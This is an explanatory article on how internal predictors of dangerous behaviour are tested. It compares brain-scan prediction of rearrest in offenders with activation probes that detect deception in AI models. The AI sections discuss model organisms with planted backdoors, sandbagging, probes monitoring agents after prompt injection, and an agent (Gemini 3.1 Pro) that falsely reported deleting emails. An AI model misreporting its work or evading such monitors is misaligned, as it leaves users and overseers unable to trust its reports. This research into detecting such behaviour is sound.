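# Ground truth for testing internal predictors of dangerous behaviour in offenders and AI models

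## How a predictor that looks inside a brain or a model is tested

An internal predictor uses measurements from inside a system, such as a human brain or an AI model, to predict or detect its behaviour. Two fields build these predictors for dangerous behaviour. In forensic psychology and psychiatry, researchers scan offenders' brains to try to predict who will offend again after release. In AI safety, researchers examine the internal activity of language models to try to detect whether a model is lying or has a goal its developers did not intend.

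To show that a predictor works, researchers studying brains or AI models need cases where they already have the right answer. The ground truth is the actual state of affairs that the predictor should identify. In practice, researchers have labels, which are the answers someone has recorded for each case, such as "dangerous" or "not deceptive". Labels can be wrong, or they can be right about something slightly different from what people care about, in which case they are called proxy labels. For instance, rearrest is a proxy label for reoffending.

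### Brain scans and probes

Neuroprediction means predicting a person's future behaviour from the structure or activity of the brain. *Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice* (Tortora, Meynen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for forecasts of illness and treatment outcomes as well as of crime. The measurement typically comes from a brain scan during a task. Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues (2013), in *Neuroprediction of future rearrest*, scanned 96 male prisoners who had to press a button whenever they saw an X and hold back whenever they saw a K. The X came up 84% of the time, so pressing became a habit and holding back took effort. Each man's score was the difference between his brain response when he pressed wrongly and his response when he pressed correctly, averaged over a small sphere in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that helps to register errors.

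On the AI side the raw material is the model's activations, the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on those numbers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the usual recipe. They run labelled texts through the model and save the activations from one layer near the middle of the network. Each token (a word or a piece of one) then has a vector of activations x, and the simplest probe, a linear one, has a single vector of weights w. The score of a text is

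score = σ(average of w·x over all tokens + b)

where b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until texts with a positive label score near 1 and the others near 0. If a new text scores above a chosen threshold, the system raises an alarm. The running cost is tiny, because the model computes its activations anyway. Google already uses probes of this kind in Gemini, though to catch users who want help with cyberattacks and not to catch the model deceiving anyone.

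Researchers use one set of labels to train a probe and another to test whether it works. The same systematic error can occur in both sets, in which case the test won't reveal it.

### Why look inside at all

A parole board has to decide whether to release someone before it can know how that person will behave. Current risk assessment tools rely mostly on factors such as criminal history, age and drug use, and *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* (Haveman, Jin and van Dongen, 2026) puts their accuracy at 65–75%. Tortora and colleagues report that low-risk classifications are often correct, but that about half of the people classified as high-risk are misclassified, and some of them stay locked up as a result. The hope is that brain measures will add information that the older risk factors miss, but Haveman and colleagues find that little of the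 research on them has reached practice.

With AI models, the worry is more that the behaviour is hidden. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. A strategically deceptive system could be helpful throughout its safety tests and act differently after release. If it were capable enough, its behaviour under test would look almost exactly like that of an honest model. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) give the same reason for wanting probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They acknowledge that this approach assumes a model that conceals its objectives will form some coherent internal representation of them, which a probe could find. Researchers still dispute whether it would.

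Researchers can test a method for predicting reoffending by waiting a few years to see who reoffends, but they cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a detector was right about deception that an AI model's behaviour does not reveal.

### A validation, step by step

A validation starts with a collection of cases, which may be released prisoners, conversations, or whole models. A result for one kind of case may not hold for another. The researchers label each case, then test the predictor on cases that weren't used to build it, because a flexible method can fit the quirks of its training data perfectly and still fail on new data. Tortora and colleagues warn that small samples make this problem worse, giving accuracy estimates that are unstable and too high, and they cite a recommendation of at least several hundred observations. That many brain scans would be expensive. Text costs less, and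 Kramár and colleagues were able to use three separate sets of prompts. They trained the probe on one, chose the threshold with another, and tested the probe on a third that was deliberately different in kind from the first two.

The remaining step is to compare the scores with the labels. Suppose, with invented counts, that a predictor scores 1,000 cases, the labels are perfect, and the researchers have fixed a threshold.

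| | Truly dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are actually dangerous, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity, which AI papers usually call "recall", is the share of dangerous cases that the predictor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that it classifies correctly, here 89%. A predictor that never flagged anyone would have an accuracy of 90%.

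Of the 170 flagged cases, only 80 are dangerous, so more than half of the alarms are false. The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. If the sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same but only 10 cases in 1,000 are dangerous, the predictor catches 8 of them and raises 99 false alarms, so about 7% of its alarms are correct. If half of the cases are dangerous, 89% are correct. Tyagi and Heimersheim expect real monitoring of AI models to turn up a handful of misaligned examples among thousands of ordinary ones, but they test AI probes on a set with equal numbers of each. Such a test can measure sensitivity and the false positive rate, since neither depends on the mix, but it doesn't show how often an alarm would be right in use.

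Papers on both sides often sum up a predictor in one further number, the AUC (AUROC in many AI papers). It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. In the notation of Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*,

AUC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of a positive case and S⁻ that of a negative one. If two dangerous cases score 0.9 and 0.6 and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs, the dangerous case wins five of them, and the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

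The AUC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but it can mislead about how well an alarm will work. Gao monitored an AI agent that had just read a message containing an attacker's instructions, and used a probe to predict whether the agent would carry them out. The probe had an AUC of 0.92, but with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of safe cases, it caught none of the 38 unsafe ones. (Gao had wanted at least 40 unsafe cases and so treats the result as thin.) Both results are possible together. Suppose 8% of safe cases score higher than every unsafe case and the other 92% score lower than all of them. The AUC is then 0.92, but any threshold high enough to flag only 5% of safe cases is above the score of every unsafe case.

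### Event, disposition and internal state

Everything above takes the labels as given, but "dangerous" can mean at least three different things, and a label that is accurate for one may be a poor indicator of the others.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on simulated everyday tasks such as sorting email. In one case, the model Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up a mailbox. It used up its quota of queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. The event to be labelled is the false report to the user, which the log of the agent's actions can confirm. A language model assigns the labels by comparing what the agent told the user with what it had seen and done. It excludes honest failures and makes no finding about intent. These labels can be wrong, but they can be checked against the log.

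A single event is weak evidence of whether a model is disposed to make such reports, and the same is true of a person's disposition to violence. A man with a strong tendency to violence may never encounter a situation that triggers it, while someone with almost none may offend once in extraordinary circumstances. Tortora and colleagues describe neuroprediction as predicting an individual's dispositions, but studies have to check those predictions against events, and their findings apply primarily to groups. Haveman and colleagues list applying group findings to individuals among the method's unsolved problems. AI researchers have an advantage because they can run the same model on the same task a thousand times and count how often the behaviour occurs, whereas a released prisoner's life can be observed only once.

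Testers also have to establish whether the model intended to mislead. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from animal research that runs from instinct, as when an opossum plays dead to fool predators, to the bluff of a poker player, who acts because of what the opponent will come to believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice is probably nearer to the opossum, even though its answers look deceptive. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour follows the other party's beliefs or only a cue such as the name. This is harder with language models than with animals, because animals' basic drives are fairly clear, while a language model's beliefs and goals are both in doubt.

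Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, try to make this manageable by dropping intent and asking only whether a model says something it believes to be false. Even that may not be clear from the text. Two of their models give the same denial of having a certain hidden goal, but only one has the goal, so only its denial is a lie, and only someone who knows how each model was made can label them correctly. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: clear evidence earlier in the conversation, the model's answer once they remove any pressure to say otherwise, or training in which the model could not have done well without acquiring the belief. This working rule is sensible but does not remove the difficulty. Smith and colleagues point out that a model that gives a wrong answer whenever it sees a trigger may know the answer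 is wrong, or may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

The rearrest studies mostly avoid this problem. Haveman and colleagues distinguish neural data, which describe the brain, from mental data, which are inferences about what somebody thinks or intends. A study that relates brain activity to later arrests doesn't need to label anyone's intentions.

### Recorded outcomes and constructed cases

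One way to get labels is to check records of what happened later. Aharoni and colleagues had a commercial background-check service search for arrests after each man's release. But if a man reoffends and the police never catch him, he gets the same label as a man who did not reoffend, and a correct prediction that he would reoffend counts as wrong. How much do such labelling errors limit the accuracy that anyone can claim?

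The other way is to construct cases so that the answer is known from the start. As Africa and Mani explain in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the ground truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown, so AI researchers mostly construct their cases. They do this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained or instructed to show some bad or unusual behaviour so that they can study it. The term comes from biology, where it means a species that scientists study in place of humans because it is easier to experiment on. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues argued that research should begin with models that are deceptive by design, because a model that is very good at deceiving will escape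 detection.

Many model organisms contain a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *AuditBench* (2026) also lists models that deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities and models that tamper with their own reward. The label still has to be checked, because fine-tuning can fail to produce the intended misbehaviour, as it did in runs that Africa and Mani had to discard. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend measuring how often the behaviour appears with and without the trigger, since a model may have learned to misbehave all the time. Such checks provide good evidence of events and dispositions but weaker evidence of internal states. Smith and colleagues caution against assuming that a model holds a belief just because it was trained to.

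Even when the labels are correct, a test on model organisms assumes, as Wang and colleagues put it, that they represent deployed models well enough for the findings to carry over. Hubinger and colleagues recognised this problem early and arranged model organisms along a scale. At one end, researchers train the behaviour in directly, which shows only that a model is capable of it. Further along, the behaviour appears under ordinary training, and at the far end it survives training designed to prevent it. Developers would learn much more about the models they are going to release from evidence at the far end, but nobody planted the behaviour there, so researchers can't label a model by what they put into it. Accurate labels for planted misalignment, meaning unwanted goals or behaviour that somebody put into a model on purpose, therefore don't settle whether a detector that finds it also finds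 misalignment that arises without anyone intending it.

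## Brain activity and rearrest in the New Mexico prison studies

Neuroprediction studies use recorded outcomes as labels, and much of the research on reoffending is based on one group of prisoners. Aharoni and colleagues recruited 96 men in two New Mexico state prisons and scanned them before release in a mobile MRI unit. The men were 20 to 52 years old, had no psychosis or traumatic brain injury, and were paid a dollar an hour, the usual rate for prison work. They left prison between 2007 and 2010, and in the summer of 2011 a background-check service searched national, state and county records for new arrests. The average follow-up was just under three years and the longest about four.

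Ten raters sorted the arrests into 27 types of felony (the more serious class of crime in US law) and left out minor parole and probation violations. About 53% of the men were arrested again at least once, about 42% for a non-violent offence and 9% (nine men) for a violent one. Nine men were too few to analyse separately, so the study doesn't show whether the scan predicts violence, which is what most people mean when they call an offender dangerous.

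### A halved hazard

Aharoni and colleagues expected people whose brains respond weakly to their own errors to be slower to correct their behaviour. They chose the brain region in advance by giving the same button-pressing task to 102 healthy people who were not offenders and finding the spot in the anterior cingulate cortex where activity after errors was highest. This was a good precaution, because a researcher who searches the whole brain for correlations with rearrest will usually find one. They also picked a control region, further forward in the medial prefrontal cortex, that the task did not engage.

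To relate the scans to the arrests they used Cox regression, a standard method for data on how long it takes until something happens:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(B₁x₁ + B₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the hazard, roughly the chance that a man who has gone t months without a new arrest will be arrested in the next month. The baseline h₀(t) is the hazard for a man with average scores, the x's are the differences between this man's scores and the average, and the B's are weights estimated from the data. The hazard ratio, exp(B), is the factor by which the hazard is multiplied when a score rises by one unit. A ratio of 1 means no relationship. The method handles unequal follow-up by counting each man only for the months in which a new arrest would have shown up.

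With the brain score as the only predictor, the hazard ratio was 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.97, which only just excludes 1, the value for no relationship. The main analysis also included the men's age, their alcohol and drug history, their error rate on the task, and their scores on a psychopathy checklist that clinicians fill in from interviews and files. The hazard ratio for the brain score was then 0.51 (0.34 to 0.76), so each extra unit of activity after errors was associated with roughly half the hazard. For non-violent felonies alone, the hazard ratio was 0.41 (0.26 to 0.67). Activity in the control region had no significant relationship with rearrest.

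Aharoni and colleagues summarized this by saying that the odds of rearrest were about twice as high for a man with low activity as for one with high activity. This compares men who are alike on all the other predictors. When the researchers split the group at the median, the raw rearrest rate was 60% in the low-activity half and 46% in the high-activity half, or about 1.3 times as high.

### How well would it predict?

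An association can be real and still be of little use for prediction. If each half had 48 men, the two percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low activity | 29 | 19 | 48 |
| High activity | 22 | 26 | 48 |
| Total | 51 | 45 | 96 |

Suppose the only thing anyone knows about a man is which half he belongs to. There are 51 × 45 = 2,295 ways to pair a rearrested man with one who was not. In 29 × 26 = 754 of them the rearrested man is in the low half and the other is in the high half, so the split ranks them correctly. In another 1,123 pairs both men are in the same half, which counts as a tie. The AUC is therefore

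(754 + ½ × 1,123) / 2,295 ≈ 0.57

A parole board that held back every man in the low-activity half would have detained 29 who were later arrested and 19 who were not, and released 22 others who were later arrested. Its predictions would have been correct for 57% of the men, compared with 53% if it had assumed that every man would be arrested again.

Splitting at the median discards information, so the full score could do somewhat better than this. But Aharoni and colleagues had fitted their model to all 96 men and had no others to test it on. They published their data, and within weeks the neuroscientist Poldrack (2013), in *How well can we predict future criminal acts from fMRI data?*, used it to test predictions for men left out of the fitting. With a statistician's help, he first reproduced the published result. He then used cross-validation, fitting the model to nine tenths of the men,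 predicting rearrest for the remaining tenth, and rotating until every man had a prediction from a model fitted without his data. He repeated this procedure 100 times with different divisions.

Poldrack measured the error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for arrest, 0 for none). Perfect forecasts score 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Over the 48 months, a model that gave every man the same forecast scored 0.214. Adding the brain measure lowered this to 0.207, and adding age as well lowered it to 0.203. The scan therefore helped predict rearrest among men the model had not seen, but it reduced the error by only about 3%. Poldrack called the gain "exceedingly small" and pointed out that a cheaper measure that nobody had collected might do as well.

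In 2014 Aharoni and several of the same co-authors published a follow-up, *Predictive accuracy in the neuroprediction of rearrest*. They assessed discrimination (how well the model separates men who are rearrested from men who aren't) and calibration (whether the predicted probabilities match the actual rates), and judged both modest to strong. When a reader asked Poldrack about the paper, he replied that it still did not examine prediction out of sample. The paper did simplify the model by dropping the task error rate, which had caused overfitting, and the group's later studies used this version.

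### The same men again

*Multimodal imaging measures predict rearrest* (Steele, Claus and colleagues, 2015) examined 45 of the 96 men who had also done the task while wearing scalp electrodes. Electrodes locate brain activity less precisely than a scanner but can follow it over milliseconds. Of the 45, 24 were arrested again. The useful signal was a wave that peaks 200 to 400 milliseconds after an error, which was larger in the men who were rearrested.

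This time the researchers cross-validated, leaving out one man at a time. A simple regression model using only the cingulate measure classified 25 of the 45 men correctly, with an AUC of 0.548. Predicting rearrest for everyone would have been correct for 24. They then tried support vector machines, classifiers that can draw a curved boundary between two groups, with eleven combinations of brain and background measures. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 78%. The best model combined the cingulate measure with the electrode data and identified 83% of the men who were rearrested.

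The 78% accuracy corresponds to 32 of 41 men, so one man changes the figure by more than two percentage points. Cross-validation ensures that no model is tested on the cases it was trained on, but it doesn't correct for picking the best of eleven models afterwards, since some will look better than others by luck. Adding the men's ages, psychopathy scores and drug histories to the best model lowered its accuracy to 73%, a difference of two men. Steele and colleagues asked for larger samples and replications.

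*The Neuroprediction of Recidivism*, Allen's 2021 doctoral dissertation, supervised by Aharoni, reports further results from the same group. Allen measured how closely activity in the cingulate rose and fell with activity in the insula, another region that responds to errors, while 91 of the men were at rest. A model of non-violent rearrest that used only age and psychopathy scores had an AUC of 0.682 at six months after release. Adding this connectivity and the original cingulate measure raised the AUC to 0.748, but the full model's AUC was only 0.671 for predictions over three years.

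These studies show that several brain measures relate to rearrest in one group of men, but they add little evidence that the original finding was right. If the men who were rearrested had low cingulate activity by chance, that coincidence would carry over into each new analysis of the same group.

### Other offenders and other scans

Younger offenders reoffend more often, and *Age of gray matters* (Kiehl, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the apparent age of a person's brain predicts reoffending better than their actual age. Kiehl was also a co-author of the 2013 study. The team trained a model to estimate age from structural scans of 1,332 imprisoned men. They could include so many because this step required only the men's ages, which prisons know almost without error. Only the final test required arrest records, so the evidence about reoffending comes from just 93 offenders.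 In that test, measures of brain age in the inferior frontal cortex and around the amygdala improved on models that used chronological age.

*Prediction of recidivism in a long-term follow-up of forensic psychiatric patients* (Delfin, Krona and colleagues, 2019) studied 44 people whom Swedish courts had sentenced to psychiatric care. As part of the court's investigation, clinicians had scanned them using a radioactive tracer that shows blood flow in the resting brain. The label was a new conviction, which 16 of the patients received over an average of ten years. The study used a random forest, which combines the predictions of thousands of decision trees. With traditional risk factors alone, its AUC was 0.69 and its accuracy was 64%, the same accuracy as predicting that nobody would be reconvicted. Adding blood flow in eight large brain regions raised the AUC to 0.81 and the accuracy to 82%,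 which increased the number of patients classified correctly from about 28 to 36.

Each tree made predictions only for patients whose data had not been used to build it, which gives some protection against overfitting. But Watts, de Azevedo Cardoso and colleagues (2022) noted in their meta-analysis, *Predicting criminal and violent outcomes in psychiatry*, that there was no separate test set. Of the twenty studies they reviewed, this was the only one that used brain imaging. Others did about as well without it. One model reached 85% accuracy in 259 offenders using demographic data and clinical scales. The populations differ too much for a fair comparison, but an accuracy in the low eighties doesn't by itself show that brain imaging was useful.

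In a 2026 summary of the field, Haveman and colleagues cite the 78% from New Mexico and the 82% from Sweden as signs that brain data may improve risk assessment. Both figures come from samples of fewer than 50 people. The studies also measured different things, so the Swedish result does not replicate the New Mexico finding about errors and the cingulate.

*The role of intimate partner violence perpetrators' resting state functional connectivity* (2024) used resting brain connectivity to predict which men would reoffend in the year after a treatment programme for partner violence. The model's accuracy was 75%, but its precision for recidivists, the share of flagged men who did reoffend, was zero, so all of its correct predictions were for men who did not reoffend.

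Two studies tested the cingulate measure on new groups of men, and neither confirmed the original result. Zijlmans, Marhe and colleagues (2021), in *The predictive value of neurobiological measures for recidivism*, followed 127 delinquent young men and found no link between recidivism and cingulate activity after errors. Younger people tend to show weaker error-related activity, which might explain this result. In the same sample, however, Haveman and colleagues report that predictions from prior convictions, cannabis use and aggression were 68–75% accurate, and that adding biological measures such as error processing raised this to 72–80%.

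Age is a less convincing explanation for the other failure. In the dissertation, Allen tested the 2014 model on a larger group of men from the same New Mexico research programme, using the same task and brain coordinates. In the main analyses, which included between 183 and 213 men, cingulate activity did not significantly predict felony arrests, non-violent arrests or violent arrests within four years. When Allen used the full follow-up period and all 290 men, those with low activity were 1.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent felony, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). Allen did not reproduce the strongest result of 2013, which was for non-violent felonies. Allen was a student of the study's lead author and copied its methods closely, so it is hard to attribute the difference to hostility or carelessness.

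### The reversal in women

The dissertation also covered 248 women from New Mexico prisons. Allen, Aharoni and colleagues published that part as a journal article, *Hemodynamic activity in the limbic system predicts reoffending in women* (2022). They used state and county court records to follow the women for an average of almost seven years. In that time, 97 women were rearrested for a felony, 79 of them for a non-violent one. The 29 cases of violent felony were again too few to analyse separately.

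Brain activity after errors did predict non-violent arrests, but in the opposite direction. Among the men of 2013, low activity went with rearrest, and among the women high activity did. (One sentence in the article's discussion has this the wrong way round, but the abstract and the hazard ratios are clear.)

| Hazard ratio per unit of cingulate activity | Men, 2013 | Women, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent felony | 0.41 (0.26–0.67) | 1.40 (1.06–1.84) |
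| Any felony | 0.51 (0.34–0.76) | 1.25 (0.97–1.60) |
| Any arrest | not analysed | no predictive value |

Adding the brain measure to age and psychopathy scores raised the AUC for non-violent felonies from 0.683 to 0.701. Out of 1,000 pairs of one woman who was arrested and one who wasn't, the model with the brain measure would rank about 18 more correctly.

Allen and colleagues call the study an out-of-sample extension of the earlier model. It was out of sample in that they fixed the brain region and the list of predictors beforehand, but they estimated the weights afresh from the women's data, which allowed the weight on brain activity to change sign. Applying the men's formula unchanged would have given lower risk scores to the women with high activity, who were more likely to be arrested. As a test of the predictor that Aharoni and colleagues built in 2013, the result counts as a failure,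 even though the same brain region was statistically significant both times.

### What the measure tracks

If weak error signals make people slow to learn from their mistakes and so more likely to reoffend, weak signals should also accompany other signs of poor self-control. There is little evidence that they do. In the 2013 sample, men with lower cingulate activity made more errors on the task, but activity explained only about 4% of the variation in errors, and errors did not predict rearrest. Among the 290 men in the dissertation, activity was higher in younger men and in men with more antisocial and impulsive traits, the opposite of what the theory would suggest. Activity was not significantly related to scores on a standard impulsiveness questionnaire or to a history of drug or alcohol abuse.

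Allen and colleagues looked for reasons why women might differ. They considered anxiety because women are more prone to it in a scanner and stress also activates the cingulate, but cingulate activity in their sample was unrelated to anxiety scores. Traits of borderline personality disorder, which are more common among imprisoned women, were associated with higher activity, but too weakly to explain the link with arrest. The women may also have used a different mental strategy to hold back their responses. Earlier research offers some support for a real sex difference, because it linked error-related activity to lower impulsiveness in men and higher impulsiveness in women.

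Alternatively, there may never have been much of an effect. Small studies that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate effects, and the results from the larger sample of men suggest that the smaller study did. The women's result is not especially strong either (p = 0.018), and it comes from a research programme that has looked at men and women, several categories of crime and more than one follow-up period. Researchers could confirm a true sex difference easily enough by writing down the weights and the expected direction for each sex, then applying them to new people without refitting.

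In the women, the relationship also depended on the type of arrest. It was clearest for non-violent felonies, weaker for all felonies and absent for all arrests. This is just as awkward, because a measure of someone's general tendency to break the law should be related, at least weakly, to arrests of every kind. A shortage of cases can't explain the pattern, because each broader category contains more arrests, and more cases make an effect of a given size easier to detect.

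Allen and colleagues conclude that the cingulate is more strongly related to specific outcomes than to general ones. That is possible, but non-violent felonies are a fairly broad category that includes major theft, fraud and drug offences, and it isn't obvious why poor impulse control should show up in fraud more than in assault. In the larger group of men, the only hint of an effect was for violent crime. Broader categories may also contain more arrests that depend on things other than the person's conduct, in which case rearrest as a label is part of the problem. On the present evidence, the measure is at best weakly related to some arrests in some groups, and nobody has shown that it tracks a disposition to offend.

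### Use on individuals

None of the research teams recommends using these measures to decide what happens to a particular person. Aharoni and colleagues wrote in 2013 that, even if their results held up, whether anyone should make predictions about individuals would depend on sensitivity and specificity in large random samples, the legal standard of proof, and offenders' rights. They doubted that brain measures alone could ever outperform existing risk tools and thought the measures might at most supplement those tools. They expected that courts, if they ever admitted such evidence, would do so in decisions with a low standard of proof, such as access to treatment, and not in sentencing. Steele and colleagues warned against using any neuropredictive measure at this stage to identify an individual's risk.

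Allen is somewhat more hopeful. In the dissertation, Allen reports that brain data improved predictive accuracy by 1.4 to 6.6 percentage points in the models where it helped, and argues that even small gains have value in decisions where the default is harsh and a low score can only help, such as bail, early release or a transfer to a drug court. But when early release depends on a low score, a prisoner whose brain scan raises the score stays in prison longer, and if the scan's weight has the wrong sign for that prisoner's group, the wrong people will be kept in prison.

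## What arrest records miss

The New Mexico teams checked all their predictors against arrests. For an offence to show up as an arrest, a victim or witness has to report it, or the police have to come across it themselves. The police then have to record it as a crime, work out who did it and arrest that person, and the researchers have to find the arrest in the databases they search. If any of these steps fails, the study counts a man who reoffended as one who did not.

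### From offence to label

The best American figures on reporting come from the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a large sample of households about crimes against them, including those they never reported to the police. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates that the police heard about 47.9% of violent crimes and 30.5% of property crimes in 2024. Some victims don't report crimes because they fear reprisals or don't want to get the offender into trouble. Others think the police can't help, or consider the matter private or trivial.

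Reporting varies widely by type of crime. Victims reported 75% of car thefts but only about 25% of other thefts, not counting burglaries. For sexual assault, the share reported fell from 46% in 2023 to 24% in 2024, while for robbery it rose from 42% to 73%. Both changes are statistically significant, but victims' habits seem very unlikely to have changed so much in a year. The 2024 estimates are also less precise than usual because half the sample answered a new version of the questionnaire.

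The police don't record every report as a crime, as *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) points out. The survey implies that the police were told of about 1.5 million rapes and other sexual assaults, robberies and aggravated assaults in 2024, while the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) implies that they recorded about 1.2 million violent crimes that year. This comparison is rough because the two systems define crimes differently and the survey has sampling error, so unrecorded reports probably explain only part of the difference.

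The FBI also publishes clearance rates, the share of recorded crimes that the police consider solved. Most clearances are arrests, but some are "exceptional", for instance when the police know who did it but the victim won't cooperate. Multiplying the reporting and clearance rates gives a rough chance that a crime ends in a solved case:

| | Violent crime | Property crime |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the police (2024) | 47.9% | 30.5% |
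| Cleared, if the police know of it (2025) | 47.4% | 17.4% |
| Both | about 23% | about 5% |

The violent figure would be nearer 29% without simple assaults, which the survey includes and the FBI leaves out.

These are chances per crime, and a person who keeps offending gives the police more opportunities. If every violent crime had an independent 23% chance of leading to an arrest, someone who committed five would have a 73% chance of being arrested at least once. For five property crimes, the chance would be only about 24%. Real offences aren't independent, but rearrest still picks out frequent offenders much better than occasional ones, and violent offenders better than thieves. This is a problem for the 2013 brain study, whose strongest result was for non-violent felonies, which include theft.

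Even when an offence leads to an arrest, the arrest may be missing from the database a study uses. Aharoni and colleagues commissioned a more thorough search than many studies manage, but Zilka and colleagues used records from Harris County, Texas, which contain no arrests made anywhere else. A man who moves away and keeps offending would therefore appear to have stopped. Positive labels can also be wrong, because the police sometimes arrest the wrong person.

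The chance that an offence leads to an arrest also changes from year to year. CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* gives preliminary survey results in which robbery fell by 27% and aggravated assault by 31%. In the FBI's figures, robbery fell by 18.5% and aggravated assault by only 7.2%, while arrests for violent crime fell by about 2% among police agencies that supplied data for both years. Only 53% of eligible households completed the survey, so its figures may exaggerate the fall. But if they are roughly right, a violent offence was more likely to lead to an arrest in 2025 than in 2024. Arrest-based labels in a study that followed people across both years would then change even if those people's conduct did not.

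### Asking the patients

Heilbrun and Witte (1999), in *The MacArthur Risk Assessment Study*, recount that nearly all the early research on violence by psychiatric patients relied on official records, most often rearrest for a violent offence, and so significantly underestimated how often patients were violent. In 1981 the psychologist John Monahan reviewed that research and concluded that clinicians who predicted violence were wrong more often than right. Some of the predictions counted as wrong may have been correct, because the records missed the violence. If records show violence by only a third of violent patients, a clinician whose predictions of violence were always correct would appear to be wrong two times out of three.

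The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study combined arrest records with interviews to measure violence more completely. Between 1992 and 1995 it enrolled 1,136 patients aged 18 to 40 from psychiatric wards in Kansas City, Pittsburgh and Worcester, Massachusetts. The University of Virginia School of Law's *MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Data* describes three sources of information. Interviewers contacted each patient every ten weeks for a year after discharge and asked about aggressive behaviour since the last interview. On the same schedule they questioned an informant the patient had named as most familiar with his or her behaviour. The researchers also obtained arrest and rehospitalisation records.

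An act counted as violent if it was an assault that caused injury, a sexual assault, an assault with a weapon, or a threat with a weapon in hand. Hitting someone without injuring them went into a separate, milder category. Two coders reviewed every act that any source mentioned and settled on a single account of it.

Steadman and colleagues published the first results in 1998. About ten years later, Torrey, Stanley and colleagues published a debate in *Psychiatric Services* between two critics of the study and several of its authors. Both sides accept the basic count. The researchers managed to follow 951 patients after discharge, for an average of 41 weeks. In that time, 262 of them (27.5%) committed at least one violent act, for a total of 608 acts.

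The acts were very unevenly spread. Twenty-one patients committed five or more each, and three of those committed 21, 25 and 41. The other 241 violent patients must therefore have averaged fewer than two each. A study that relied on arrests would be most likely to label patients like these as harmless.

A fuller count also changes what a positive label means. About half of the incidents consisted of kicking, biting, choking, hitting or beating someone, 26% involved a weapon, 3% involved forced sex and 1% ended in a death. The critics consider the overall rate high, but the researchers answer that "high" is a matter of judgement and that most of the violence caused no serious injury. This disagreement matters to anyone building a predictor, because a method that identified the 262 patients well might not help identify the three who killed someone, and three cases are far too few to test it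 on.

Measured rates of violence also depend on how a study counts it. The critics compare the MacArthur result with the Triangle Mental Health Survey, which found serious violence in 14% of 169 discharged patients over 18 months. That is about half the MacArthur rate, over a longer period, although both studies questioned patients and people close to them. The MacArthur researchers suggest that the survey found less violence because it did not use criminal and hospital records, but the critics acknowledge that definitions of violence and mixtures of diagnoses also vary between studies. A predictor tested in two such studies could easily appear more accurate in one only because the labels differed.

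The additional sources can also be wrong. Patients can forget what they did in the past ten weeks, or lie about it. They also chose their own informants, although the interviewer suggested someone else if the informant saw the patient less than once a week. Nearly half of the informants were relatives, and 51% of the violence was against relatives, so some informants had probably been victims. Victims know what happened, but they may play it down or, after a quarrel, exaggerate it. With more sources, a study usually misses fewer violent acts but may also collect more false reports. The coders could compare accounts, but they had no independent way to tell which was true.

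Refusals are a bigger problem. Participants had to sign a consent form, sit through a two-hour interview and let researchers question a friend or relative every ten weeks. Of the patients with schizophrenia whom the researchers approached, 43.7% declined, a higher proportion than for other diagnoses. The study found less violence in schizophrenia than in depression or bipolar disorder. The critics say this was almost certainly because patients who were paranoid, or who did not believe they were ill, refused to take part. The researchers call that "pure speculation" and point to other biases that made their sample more violent than the patients they missed.

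Data from the people who agreed to take part can't show how violent the people who refused were. If the patients with schizophrenia who refused were twice as violent as those who agreed, the true rate for that diagnosis would be about 1.4 times the measured rate. Arrest databases have many faults, but they avoid this problem because they don't need the offender's consent.

### Who gets caught

Missing offences would do less damage if all offenders were equally likely to be caught. A predictor would then look weaker than it is, but it would not systematically favour one kind of person over another. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested whether they are equally likely to be caught for violent crime. They used about 3.5 million incidents that police agencies in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016, keeping only those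 with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or White.

| Share of incidents that led to an arrest | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
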